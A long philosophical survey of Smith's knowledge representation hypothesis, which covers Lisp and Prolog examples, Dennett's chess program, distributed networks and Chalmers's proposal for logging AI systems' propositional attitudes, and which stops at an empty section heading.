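Smith described the hypothesis as one "adopted by most A.I. researchers", though people often cite it as if he had proposed it as his own view. He also explained why it had caught on. Early programs used very general methods and minimal descriptions of the subject, and were hard to make effective in particular cases. Researchers reacted by writing specific procedures for simple worlds, but these procedures, though they worked, were brittle. Putting general knowledge into representations, and leaving only the control of the reasoning to procedures, seemed to combine the advantages of both approaches.

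Smith then distinguished a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. The strong version is that knowing is necessarily representational, so anything that knows something must have parts of the required kind. The weak version is that it is possible to build a knower out of such parts. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and said he was also sceptical of the weak one.

A machine that plainly knew things but had no parts that met both conditions would refute the strong version but not the weak one. A logic-based machine that everyone agreed really knew something would establish the weak version, but it would not show that other designs must fail. If the strong version were true and the weak one false, nobody could build a machine that knew anything, which would be the worst case for AI.

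Smith's doubts came partly from the state of the field. The same survey listed more than thirty representation systems under active development, and none had won wide acceptance. Researchers used "node", "frame", "unit", "schema" and "script" with similar connotations and no clear definitions. They didn't agree on whether a representation has to resemble what it represents, as an image does, or whether "representation" just means "symbol". Smith thought that finding out what the hypothesis meant was one of the hardest tasks, and described his interest as "more a concern to make it clear than to defend or deny it". He assumed it was true throughout his investigation, but reminded readers that they didn't have to believe it.

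### What a symbol stands for and what processing it does

Most of the dissertation is about Lisp, and its main idea helps to explain why the hypothesis has two conditions. In Lisp, the operator comes first, so `(+ 2 3)` is the sum of 2 and 3. A programmer can ask what this expression stands for, and the answer is the number five. She can also ask what happens when the machine processes it, and the answer is that the machine returns the numeral 5. A number is an abstract quantity and a numeral is a mark, so these are different answers. Smith used the Greek letter Φ, for philosophy, for what an expression stands for, and Ψ, for psychology, for what processing turns it into:

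$$\Phi\big((+\ 2\ 3)\big) = \text{the number five} \qquad \Psi\big((+\ 2\ 3)\big) = \text{the numeral } 5$$

The two are related, because the numeral 5 also stands for the number five. Processing has replaced one name for the number with a simpler one:

$$\Phi\big(\Psi(s)\big) = \Phi(s)$$

Ordinary conversation can work in the same way. If one person says "a composer who died in 1750" and another replies "J. S. Bach", they are using different words for the same man.

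Computer scientists usually explained the meaning of a Lisp expression by describing what the machine does with it. Smith thought this was backwards. The designers of Lisp made `(+ 2 3)` return 5 because they already understood it as a name for five. He also argued that nobody can ask whether a Lisp machine works correctly without an independent account of what expressions stand for. If someone builds a device and asks a neighbour whether it is correct, the neighbour needs to know what it is supposed to do. The question is empty if the device is supposed to do whatever it does.

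Once he had separated the two accounts, Smith found that Lisp was inconsistent. The expression `(CAR '(A B C))` stands for the first item of a list, which is the symbol A. When the machine processes it, it returns A, so here it returns the very thing that the expression stands for. With `(+ 2 3)` it returns another name for the thing. Smith showed that standard Lisp follows a mixed rule:

$$\Psi(s) = \Phi(s) \ \text{ if } \Phi(s) \text{ is itself a structure in the machine;} \qquad \Phi\big(\Psi(s)\big) = \Phi(s) \ \text{ otherwise}$$

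He therefore designed a new dialect, 2-Lisp, that always returns another name for the same thing, in a standard form.

Although the two accounts are independent, they can affect each other. Suppose Y is 4, and an expression first sets Y to 14 and then adds Y to 3. A theorist who ignored the processing would conclude that the expression stands for 7, but Smith held that it stands for 17. He concluded that theorists have to define the two accounts separately but sometimes work them out together.

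The first condition of the hypothesis belongs with Φ because it concerns what observers take a part to stand for, and the second belongs with Ψ because it concerns what the part leads the machine to do. The hypothesis is that the same parts of an intelligent process will meet both conditions, though neither account guarantees this.

The first condition also requires more than Φ alone provides, because an expression can have a clear meaning without being part of a propositional account. The expression `(+ 2 3)` stands for a number, and a number is neither true nor false. Smith said that in his own most advanced dialect, a programmer can set X to 3 or test whether X is 3, but cannot state that X is 3.

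### Meanings that people attribute

The part of Lisp that processes expressions is usually called an interpreter, a name Smith considered almost a great joke. When the interpreter turns `(+ 2 3)` into 5, he wrote, "the last thing it knows is that the numeral 2 denotes the number two". It responds to the shape of the numeral, which people interpret as a number.

Smith made the same point about whole machines. If he asks his home computer for the address of a friend's farm and it replies that the farm is on the west coast of Scotland, the computer has printed some stored characters, and he has connected them with Scotland. The computer has not referred to Scotland in any full sense. People, however, can mean things without an observer supplying the meaning. Smith called this semantic originality, and thought that computers did not have it, at least not yet. He described the best systems that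 researchers could then build as "causally original but semantically derivative".

Smith considered attributed meaning part of what makes something a computer. He was tempted to regard a car's electronic fuel injection module as computational, but not the car. Engineers can explain the car completely in terms of forces, heat and combustion, whereas the best explanation of the module refers to what its internal states stand for. He concluded that "computational" describes explanations rather than objects.

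When the process is a machine, therefore, only one of the two conditions depends on human interpretation. Whether a part causes behaviour is a fact about the machine, and would remain one if everybody forgot what the symbols meant. But the part states that snow is white only under an interpretation that people bring to it. Pineda agrees, and asks whether there is some natural kind of computing that could itself attribute meaning.

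The human case is more awkward for the hypothesis, which is supposed to cover minds too. If my belief about sunsets means something without outside help, an observer who reads it off my brain discovers its meaning rather than supplying it. The phrase "naturally take to represent" covers both discovering and supplying meaning, and Smith deliberately left open whether describing a computer as referring to things is a convenient truth or a convenient fiction.

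### Prolog as two languages

Smith complained that every representation system up to then had combined two languages. One was declarative and described the world, and the other, usually Lisp, controlled the reasoning. He argued that even Prolog is two languages written on top of each other, though it was supposed to be the exception because its users write logical sentences and the interpreter handles the reasoning.

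The declarative language consists of the predicates, the implications and the pattern of shared variables. It takes its meaning from standard logic, which long predates Prolog. The procedural language consists of the order of the sentences, the order of the conditions within each rule, and special marks such as the "cut", written `!`, which stops the interpreter from looking for alternatives. Swapping the two conditions in the rule about inherited colours is a change in the procedural language only. Smith therefore thought it misleading to call the use of Prolog "programming in logic".

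Smith credited Prolog with a cleanliness that Lisp lacks. Logic defines in advance what follows from a set of sentences, so a mathematician can prove that the interpreter draws only conclusions that follow. But he found the arrangement baroque, and would have preferred a single language in which a user could state both a fact about Benjamin and Charles and a fact about how the interpreter should treat clause 13.

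This matters for the hypothesis because an observer who reads a Prolog program as a set of statements reads only the declarative language, but the program's behaviour depends on both languages.

### Two programs that report colours

The two Prolog programs from Brachman and Levesque's textbook show how the conditions apply in practice. The first program has its answers written into its printing rules:

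```
printColour(sky)   :- !, write("It's yellow.").
printColour(grass) :- !, write("It's green.").
printColour(snow)  :- !, write("It's white.").
printColour(X)     :- write("Beats me.").
```

The part before `:-` is the request, and the part after it is what the interpreter does in response. The cut stops the interpreter from going on to the last line once it has found the line for grass.

The second program consults separate facts:

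```
printColour(X) :- colour(X,C), !, write("It's "), write(C), write(".").
printColour(X) :- write("Beats me.").
colour(snow,white).
colour(sky,yellow).
colour(X,C) :- madeof(X,Y), colour(Y,C).
madeof(grass,vegetation).
colour(vegetation,green).
```

Both programs give green as the colour of grass. Suppose there is a drought, and a programmer changes the last line of the second program to `colour(vegetation,brown)`. When a user asks about grass, the interpreter still uses the inheritance rule to get from grass to vegetation. It then looks up the colour of vegetation, reaches the changed line and prints "It's brown."

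The programmer can't make this change to the first program, because it contains no fact about vegetation. It will keep printing "It's green." until someone edits the line for grass, and if it had lines for moss and ivy, those would need editing too. If the programmer deletes the line about vegetation, or the line about what grass is made of, the second program prints its default answer, "Beats me."

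According to *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, only the second program follows the hypothesis. Observers can read `colour(snow,white)` as the proposition that snow is white, and the program prints "white" because the interpreter comes across that line at the right moment. The closest equivalent in the first program is the instruction about what to print when asked about snow. Brachman and Levesque doubt that this instruction represents any belief, except perhaps one about what ought to be printed. It does cause the behaviour, so the program meets the hypothesis's second condition but not its first.

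Although a reader can easily see from the first program that its author thought grass was green, the word "green" in that program is just some letters inside a longer string, and the machine can only print that string.

A system is knowledge-based in Brachman and Levesque's sense if it has a knowledge base and reasons with it as it runs. Using a logical language is not what makes it knowledge-based, since both programs are in Prolog. Nor is being right, since both programs get the color of the sky wrong.

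The textbook connects this with an idea from Zenon Pylyshyn, who called behaviour "cognitively penetrable" if it depends on what someone believes. People leave a building when the fire alarm rings unless they believe that someone is testing it, and it doesn't matter how they came to believe this. But people blink when an object approaches their eye even if they are sure it won't touch them. The second program's output about grass is like the response to the alarm, while the first program's is more like a blink.

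The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used a similar contrast to argue against the whole approach. He argued that novice chess players work out what is happening and what to do, while masters see it. If he is right, a system that reasons from explicit statements resembles a beginner, and much human expertise does not meet the first condition. Brachman and Levesque defend the approach on the suspicion that explicit knowledge helps with open-ended tasks.

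The textbook's restatement of the hypothesis is also easier to defend than the original. Smith wrote about what any intelligent process *will* contain, while the textbook says that "we will want to construct systems" with symbolic parts that have the two properties. Engineers could find this design policy worthwhile even if brains and neural networks turned out to know things in some other way.

### From a hypothesis to a test

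Pineda changes the hypothesis further, using it to sort representation schemes. A scheme satisfies the hypothesis if people can express the knowledge a process exhibits as propositions, and if that knowledge is formal and causes the process's behaviour. He says that reasoning and theorem-proving satisfy it, but classifying objects with neural networks does not.

Pineda's test has the advantage of applying to anything. Smith's hypothesis makes no prediction about a program that reports the colour of grass, because nobody thinks such a program is intelligent, but Pineda's test can still classify it. The test also avoids the question of what would convince us that a machine was intelligent, which Smith considered virtually intractable.

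The drawback of treating the hypothesis as a definition is that a definition can't turn out to be false. If engineers built an obviously intelligent network and showed that none of its parts met the first condition, they would refute the strong version of the hypothesis. Under Pineda's test, the network would only count as non-representational. His claim that neural networks fail the test is still empirical, but it no longer addresses whether intelligence requires passing the test.

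The new wording also weakens the link between the two conditions. Smith required *parts* that observers take to state what the process knows, whereas Pineda requires only that an observer be able to state what it knows. An observer can do that for the first colour program by reporting that it knows that snow is white and grass is green, and the program's lines do cause it to print those answers. The program therefore arguably meets Pineda's conditions, even though Pineda puts procedural representations on the sub-symbolic side. Smith's version excludes the program because no part of it states the colour of anything.

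Another difficulty is that a scheme doesn't behave until somebody writes a program in it. The two colour programs use the same scheme, but by the textbook's reading only one follows the hypothesis. The test therefore works better on particular programs than on languages or types of model. Pineda asks whether a propositional account is possible, whereas Smith asked whether observers would naturally give one. This difference also matters because an ingenious observer with good instruments might produce an account of a system that no ordinary observer would find natural.

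To compare symbolic and sub-symbolic information, it is probably best to keep Smith's wording but apply it as broadly as Pineda does. One can then ask whether a program or network, intelligent or not, has parts that meet the first condition, and whether those same parts meet the second.

### Smith's later views

Smith became more critical of the hypothesis over the following decades. In "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991), he responded to Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who hoped to give a machine common sense by having people enter millions of everyday facts in a formal language. Their project put the knowledge representation hypothesis into practice. Smith objected that they had gone from broad intuitions about knowledge to detailed plans without addressing the conceptual questions in between, such as whether the content of a representation depends on the situation in which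 a system uses it, and whether explicit representation should be the main focus. He thought that meaning depends on use, and that a system's participation in the world matters as much as the statements it stores.

By 1996 Smith was questioning formality itself. The second condition assumes a clean division between shapes, which act on one another inside the machine, and meanings, which observers attach from outside. In *On the Origin of Objects*, Smith (1996) criticised the formal tradition behind this division and argued for an "embedded, participatory" alternative. Toribio (1999), reviewing the book in *Extruding Intentionality from the Metaphysical Flux*, described it as an extended search for an account of computation and of "aboutness" that is neither circular nor reductive.

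The book's central image is the "middle distance". drossbucket's blog post *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) explains this as the idea that representation happens between direct causal coupling and total irrelevance. A thermometer in a bath is too closely coupled to the water to count as representing it in a rich sense, and a stone on another planet has nothing to do with the water. Someone in the next room who remembers that the bath is hot is in between, because she is separated from the water but still connected to it.

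Smith used "registration" for the way a subject takes the world to contain particular objects and properties. Registration raises a difficulty for the first condition too. The proposition that snow is white presupposes a world already divided into snow, other things and colours. A programmer who types `colour(snow,white)` has made that division before the machine does anything, and the hypothesis does not explain how she did it.

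In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith distinguished reckoning, the ability to calculate at which computers excel, from judgement. In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he applied the term "reckoning" to both "first-wave" symbolic AI and "second-wave" methods such as deep learning. The University of Toronto, where he taught, described judgement as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he argued that all existing and planned approaches to AI were limited to reckoning.

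The distinction between symbolic and sub-symbolic information matters much less on this view, because both kinds of system reckon. A machine could meet both conditions of the hypothesis and still have no judgement. Smith was writing before large language models came into wide use, but more capable systems don't by themselves refute him, because he counted even the most powerful calculation as reckoning. That also makes his claim hard to test, and a critic could fairly ask what a machine would have to do for Smith to count it as judging.

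Smith died in September 2025. MIT Press published his last book, *Computational Reflections*, in 2026, and its description repeats his dissertation's complaint that the standard theory of computing explains mechanism but almost completely ignores meaning. In his 1982 terms, computer scientists had a good theory of Ψ but still lacked one of Φ.

### How the field treats the hypothesis now

Specialists in knowledge representation still use the hypothesis to explain their field's purpose, usually without Smith's reservations. In *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, the manifesto from a July 2022 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany on the state of the field, Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023) present the hypothesis as the stance that a knowledge-based approach is essential for building any generally intelligent agent. They write that Smith "articulated"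 it and quote his wording in full, but don't mention in that discussion that he saw no reason to accept this strong version.

Delgrande and colleagues hold that declarative representations are essential for any ultimate theory of intelligence, and they say this is the majority opinion in AI, cognitive science and philosophy. Their arguments are mostly about engineering. A knowledge-based system is easy to correct, and it can explain a decision by citing the facts it used, such as a patient's allergy to a class of drugs. They concede that reasoning from explicit statements is often very slow, and that an agent looking for the shortest path is better off with a specialised algorithm than with a declarative definition of "shortest path". Their arguments are good reasons to build some systems this way, but they don't show that every intelligent system must be built this way.

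They acknowledge that some researchers disagree, particularly connectionists, and call it an open question whether general intelligence has to be knowledge-based. Nineteen years earlier, Brachman and Levesque had also called it an open research question how much intelligent behaviour needs to be knowledge-based, and had named connectionism as perhaps the most serious challenge.

The manifesto's question is narrower than the one raised by Smith's shorter version. Delgrande and colleagues have in mind a knowledge base of symbolic expressions, with separate procedures that draw inferences from it. A neural network has no such division, since the same weights store what it has learned and determine how it computes. But it might still have internal parts that observers could read as propositions and that caused its behaviour. If so, it would be a counterexample to the manifesto's version of the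 hypothesis but would support Smith's.

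## Knowledge an observer can state but no single part contains

The strong version of Smith's hypothesis is false if a machine can know something that none of its parts explicitly represents. In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described an apparent example. The designer of a chess program had told him what was wrong with a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. But none of the rival program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

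### A tendency or a belief

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes Dennett's story and asks where such a tendency could come from. One uninteresting possibility is that the program has a rule to bring out whichever piece currently has the highest rating, and that the machine stores the goal of bringing out the queen when it follows this rule. A part of the machine would then explicitly represent the goal, and an observer would find it by inspecting the running machine instead of the program's text. Cummins therefore assumes that the machine never builds such a representation.

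The tendency could still come from the order in which the machine considers moves. Suppose it starts with its least valuable pieces and turns to the queen only if no other move scores well. This should hold the queen back. But if the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, the machine will find no good moves for the lesser pieces and reach the queen too soon. Cummins gives a simpler example. A program for diagnosing faulty circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. Whenever the program is checking capacitors, an engineer can be sure that the power supply works, though the program does not record this.

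The information may also lie partly outside the machine. Directions made up of lefts, rights and a parked car can lead a driver to Cummins's house, but nobody could work out from them where the house is without checking a map or driving the route. Likewise, the chess program might be poor at controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might always respond by forcing its queen out. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out early would then really be the opponent's goal.

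In Cummins's view, a system knows or believes something only if it represents it while running, can use that representation as a premise, and can assess it against evidence. He denies that the chess machine would believe it should bring its queen out early, even if a programmer had written an instruction to do so. The machine would only execute the instruction, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. It does represent the positions of the pieces, because it stores them and reasons from them.

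If Cummins is right, Dennett's program is not a counterexample to Smith, because it has a tendency rather than knowledge. The distinction is practical as well as a matter of definition. A machine that stored the maxim about queens as a sentence could use it to predict how another copy of itself would play, or drop it after losing a few queens. Dennett's program can do neither, and its designer would have to rework the scoring or the tactics to remove the tendency. In Pylyshyn's terms, its queen moves are more like a blink than like leaving a building when the alarm rings.

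The story does count against Pineda's looser wording of the first condition, which requires only that an observer be able to state what a system knows. The designer stated what the program "thinks", and his statement predicted its play, but no part of the program contained what he stated.

### Knowledge attributed from outside

Allen Newell made this kind of attribution respectable in his 1982 paper *The Knowledge Level*, which proposed that engineers can describe a machine purely by its goals, possible actions and knowledge. This level of description has one law, the principle of rationality: if a system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. An observer who knows the system's goals and watches its choices can then attribute to it whatever knowledge makes those choices rational. Newell defined knowledge only by this role in explaining behaviour. He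 placed data structures and the programs that work on them at the level below, which he called the symbol level.

An observer who saw only the answers of the two Prolog programs that report colours would attribute the same knowledge to both, though only one of them has lines that state it. A knowledge-level description therefore can't show whether a system meets either of Smith's conditions. Newell expected the machines that fitted his description to be symbol systems underneath, so he didn't see this as a reason to give up on symbols.

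A description at the knowledge level also leaves out the computation needed to use the knowledge. The rules of chess determine which moves are best in every position, so a perfectly rational player who knew the rules would never make a mistake. A real program that stores the rules has to search for a good move, and it usually runs out of time before it has checked every possibility. It has the information about the best move only in the sense that the rules it stores determine that move.

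### The work needed to recover a fact

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, addressed this in his 1990 paper *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* He argued that people's intuitions about explicitness conflict. They tend to call information explicit if they can see it in a structure, as they see a word on a page, but they also expect explicit information to be ready for use. Kirsh gave priority to use, and argued that how explicitly a structure encodes a piece of information depends on how much computation a particular system must do to extract it. The numeral "5" encodes the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125" does, unless the system has memorised the powers of five.

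Suppose a machine has to store the number 391. It could store the numeral, which it can print immediately, or the prime factors, 17 and 23, which it has to multiply to get the number. By Kirsh's measure, the factors encode the number less explicitly. But if someone asks whether the number is divisible by 17, the factors already contain the answer, whereas a machine with only the numeral has to divide. Which format is more explicit therefore depends on the question.

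Suppose the machine encrypts the number by adding a secret key, 608, and stores the result, 999. A machine with the key can recover 391 by one subtraction. Without the key, no amount of work will help, because 999 could stand for any number. Visible form is a bad guide here, since 999 is as legible as 391. Kirsh's measure gives the right answer because it depends on who is extracting the number.

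Kirsh also proposed a stricter test, by which information is explicit only if a system can extract it in constant time, meaning the number of steps doesn't grow with the size of the task. This may be too strict, because a simple Prolog interpreter takes longer to find `colour(snow,white)` in a longer list. This model case of symbolic information would then not be explicit until a programmer added an index. The graded version seems more useful because it treats the colour of snow, which the program looks up, as more explicit than the colour of grass, which it has to infer.

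Dennett's chess program is at the far end of this scale. An observer can extract the maxim about queens by watching many games, but the program has no process for extracting it.

### Sixteen propositions in one small network

A programmer with the text of the chess program could at least trace why it moved its queen. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained a network to show that sometimes nobody could trace an answer to one stored fact rather than another, because it would make no sense to ask which fact produced it.

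Ramsey and colleagues began with how people ordinarily think of beliefs. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would let him infer that the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one he used. People also gain and lose beliefs singly. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity. It holds that beliefs are separate states with meanings, and that each can cause behaviour on one occasion and have no effect on another. This is close to Smith's two conditions applied to people.

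Their Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It has 68 weights and five biases, which are adjustable constants that the hidden and output units add to their totals. Each proposition goes in as sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Dogs are 11000011 and fur is 00001111, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. These are the sixteen propositions, with a dash for combinations that they left out:

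| | Fur | Paws | Fleas | Legs | Scales | Fins | Gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats have | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish have | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The network also gave sensible answers about propositions outside its training. It classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. The animal codes alone can't explain this, because any two of them differ in exactly four digits, so cats are no closer to dogs than to fish. But the property codes may have helped, because the network had learned that cats have fleas, and the codes for legs and fleas differ in only two digits.

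Ramsey and colleagues compare Network A with a semantic network, where each proposition has its own node, which a programmer can delete without touching the others. In Network A, many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to every answer, and each helps store many propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition helped cause an answer. If Clouseau's brain worked like this, there would be no fact about whether he had used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

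They then trained a second network, B, in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the difference would be one extra node. The differences between A and B were many and widespread, and none of them corresponded to the added proposition. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks that start from different random weights usually differ throughout even if they learn exactly the same propositions. Widespread differences therefore don't by themselves show how B stores the added proposition.

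The two networks also support a different argument. Both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would indefinitely many others trained on slightly different lists. According to Ramsey and colleagues, these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe, apart from giving the right answer. Ordinary psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a real kind, about which there can be general laws, but there is no such kind if human memory works like Network A.

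The paper concludes that if networks of this type turn out to be the best account of human memory itself, and not just of the hardware that some symbolic process runs on, then beliefs don't exist, any more than phlogiston does. Someone who is sure that Network A knows that dogs have fur could instead conclude that knowing doesn't require separate parts, and that the strong version of Smith's hypothesis is false. Ramsey and colleagues keep the requirement for separate parts and reject beliefs. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that they aren't entitled to reject beliefs. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday picture of medium-sized objects either, but nobody concludes from this that tables don't exist.

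### Separate facts in shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues had already heard several objections. The simplest was that the propositions might be stored separately in some way that is hard to see. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that they couldn't rule out such a hidden encoding and that its discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they said critics had to show that it was likely.

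Some critics proposed looking for each belief in the activity of the network's hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing that input, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The critics then suggested that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, as a sugar cube is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the dispositions for different propositions can't be separated, so it was still impossible for only one of Clouseau's beliefs to be at work.

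The philosopher Andy Clark developed the idea about hidden units further. Researchers can group a network's hidden patterns by similarity, and networks with very different weights may produce much the same groups. The standard example was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. Its hidden patterns fell into vowels and consonants, with finer groups inside these, whichever random weights the training had started from. If Networks A and B also group their propositions alike, they have something in common besides their answers, and a psychologist could state laws about it. Stich called the proposal clever but disagreed with it. Clark's proposal seems a good answer to the argument about kinds, but it doesn't settle the causal question, because similar groupings in two networks don't show that one stored fact can help cause an output while another plays no part in it.

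Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), addressed the causal question. They took the argument to assume that if a set of units and links is active, everything stored in that set is active too, and they built a network as a counterexample.

A much simpler network than theirs is enough to show why the assumption is doubtful. Suppose there are two input units and an output unit that just adds up its weighted inputs, and the network has to report the brightness of things on a scale from 1 to 10. Snow has the input pattern (1, 1) and a brightness of 10, and coal has the pattern (1, −1) and a brightness of 2. The weights 6 and 4 give both answers:

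$$6\times 1 + 4\times 1 = 10 \qquad 6\times 1 + 4\times(-1) = 2$$

Neither weight belongs to snow or to coal, and changing either one alone would spoil both answers. But the pair of weights is a sum of two simpler pairs:

$$(6,\,4) = (5,\,5) + (1,\,-1)$$

When the input is snow, the second pair contributes 1 − 1 = 0. If an engineer subtracts that pair, leaving weights of 5 and 5, the network still outputs 10 for snow, but it outputs 0 for coal, which is no answer. So the fact about coal is spread over every weight in the network, yet it doesn't affect the output for snow, and an engineer can remove it without removing the fact about snow.

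This works because the two input patterns don't interfere and the network only adds. In Network A, the animal codes all begin with the same two digits and the hidden units don't simply add, so the network may not decompose this way. A defender of Ramsey and colleagues can object that (5, 5) and (1, −1) are separate parts, in which case the memory was never distributed in the relevant sense. But the defender would then be conceding most of what Smith's hypothesis needs, since Smith required "structural ingredients" and never said that each must have its own place in the machine.

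The original argument holds only for particular networks. Inspecting Network A's weights reveals no single part that represents the fact that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues were right that this is a serious problem for anyone who assumes there must be one. But they did not show that distributed storage always rules such parts out, so the question has to be investigated for each network.

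### A log of a machine's thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a large programme of such investigation in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants researchers to interpret AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are states like believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. His long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system would take in the facts about an AI system's computation and produce a running list of its attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess-playing system records the goal of winning, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

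A log of the concepts a system is using would not be enough. A system using the concepts of killing and of humans might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Propositions alone would not be enough either, because a system that believes there has been a war is very different from one that wants a war. Current methods fall short on both counts. One method found features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, without anyone listing them in advance, and just under half of the method's 34 million units seemed interpretable. But Chalmers points out that most of these features are concepts, and that researchers would still have to discover how the model joins them into propositions and takes attitudes to those propositions.

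Thought logging also needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a unit that responds to cats represents cats. The other is that a state's content depends on how the system uses it, for instance whether amplifying the state makes the system talk about cats. Neither idea seems sufficient alone, and Chalmers expects a good theory to combine them.

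Chalmers's proposal requires less than Smith's hypothesis in one respect. He holds that a connectionist system can have propositional attitudes even if it isn't built around them, so an entry in the log needn't correspond to a separate part. He also avoids the dispute over whether machines have minds by defining attitudes so broadly that even a thermostat has some, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. In this broad sense, a log for Dennett's chess program could probably include an entry about its queen.

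An ideal log would also record the reasons for each attitude by linking it to the earlier attitudes that helped produce it. Identifying those earlier attitudes is the problem raised by the Clouseau example. If Ramsey and colleagues are right about a network, the log would have no such links to record.

Beliefs that a system isn't currently using pose another problem. Chalmers notes that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete log would be infinite. He suggests logging only active or important attitudes. Kirsh's measure would be a more principled filter, because it distinguishes a network that has stored "*p* or *q*" from one that derives it from *p* when asked, even though the two might give identical answers until an engineer removed *p*.

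*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises a worry that goes back to the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. If an interpreter's only guide is to make a system's behaviour appear as rational as possible, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit equally well. The logging system would then have no unique log to recover, and its output would depend on its designers' earlier choices. The abstract concludes that the project's supporters must either find stricter constraints or give up this approach to interpretation, but it doesn't conclude that the project is useless.

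Beliefs are in some ways harder to attribute to language models than to animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that biologists can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or a mate, and use this to infer what it believes. Nobody has a comparable list of drives for a language model. In ordinary conversation a model also only produces text, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other behaviour to show which assertion it believes. Even people's beliefs can be vague. Someone who believes they left a keycard at home may have no belief about whether it is on the bed.

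Researchers often look for a model's beliefs by training a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this method can't distinguish believing a statement from merely accepting it, that is, treating it as good enough to act on. During a trial, for example, a barrister may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one setting to the next, while acceptance varies with what is at stake, so researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe how the model behaves. This is a good objection to relying on probes alone, but a weaker one to Chalmers, who defines his project as interpreting both mechanisms and behaviour.

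The objection from indeterminacy is harder to answer, but access to a machine's insides should reduce the indeterminacy. An observer who sees only the chess program's games could explain the same moves by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early, or that it wants to attack and finds that only the queen can do so in the opening. If the program's code turns out to score moves by aggressiveness and to consider the queen last, the second explanation is better, and the designer who complained to Dennett was slightly wrong about his rival's program.

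## Why the same information is symbolic at one layer and opaque at another

Anyone who wants to check an explanation of a chess program's moves has to look inside the program, and can do so at more than one layer. The programmer wrote the rule for scoring moves as a few lines of text. Before the program played a game, software translated those lines into machine instructions, which were patterns of bits stored as physical states of the computer's memory. A person can read the rule in the text, but almost nobody could read it in the memory, although the memory determined the moves.

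### Processors and structural fields

Smith's dissertation includes a model of such layers. Its basic unit is the process, which is roughly a connected series of events in time. A process has a surface, where it interacts with the rest of the world, and computer scientists assume that it also has an interior. They usually explain the interior by dividing it into a processor, which is the active part, and a structural field, which is the collection of structures that the processor examines and changes.

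Smith's example is CHEQUERS, an imaginary program for managing someone's money. Its structural field consists of tables of balances, deposits and interest rates. The active process that works on these tables can itself be divided into a Fortran program, which is only a static structure, and a Fortran processor that runs it. A user who records a deposit deals with the surface of CHEQUERS and never with the Fortran processor, even though the processor produces all the activity.

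The division can go on for several more steps. Des Rivières (1983), in *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, gives the example of a BASIC program. The BASIC processor that runs it is a machine-language program, which is itself run by a program in microcode, the instructions built into the chip. In a note, he asks whether the same vocabulary can describe what makes the microcode run. Smith answers that it can't. At some point there is no further processor inside, only circuits whose physical behaviour amounts to a processor, and explaining them requires physics or electronics.

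Which part is the processor and which is the structural field therefore depends on the layer one starts from. To a Prolog programmer, the interpreter is the processor and the facts about colours are the field. To the chip's designer, the chip is the processor and the interpreter is a list of instructions in the field.

Smith added that a processor always deals with its field locally, as if looking through the dark with a narrow flashlight. Its next step depends only on its own state and the one element it is reading, so a stored sentence can't affect anything until the processor reaches it.

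### Implementing and compiling

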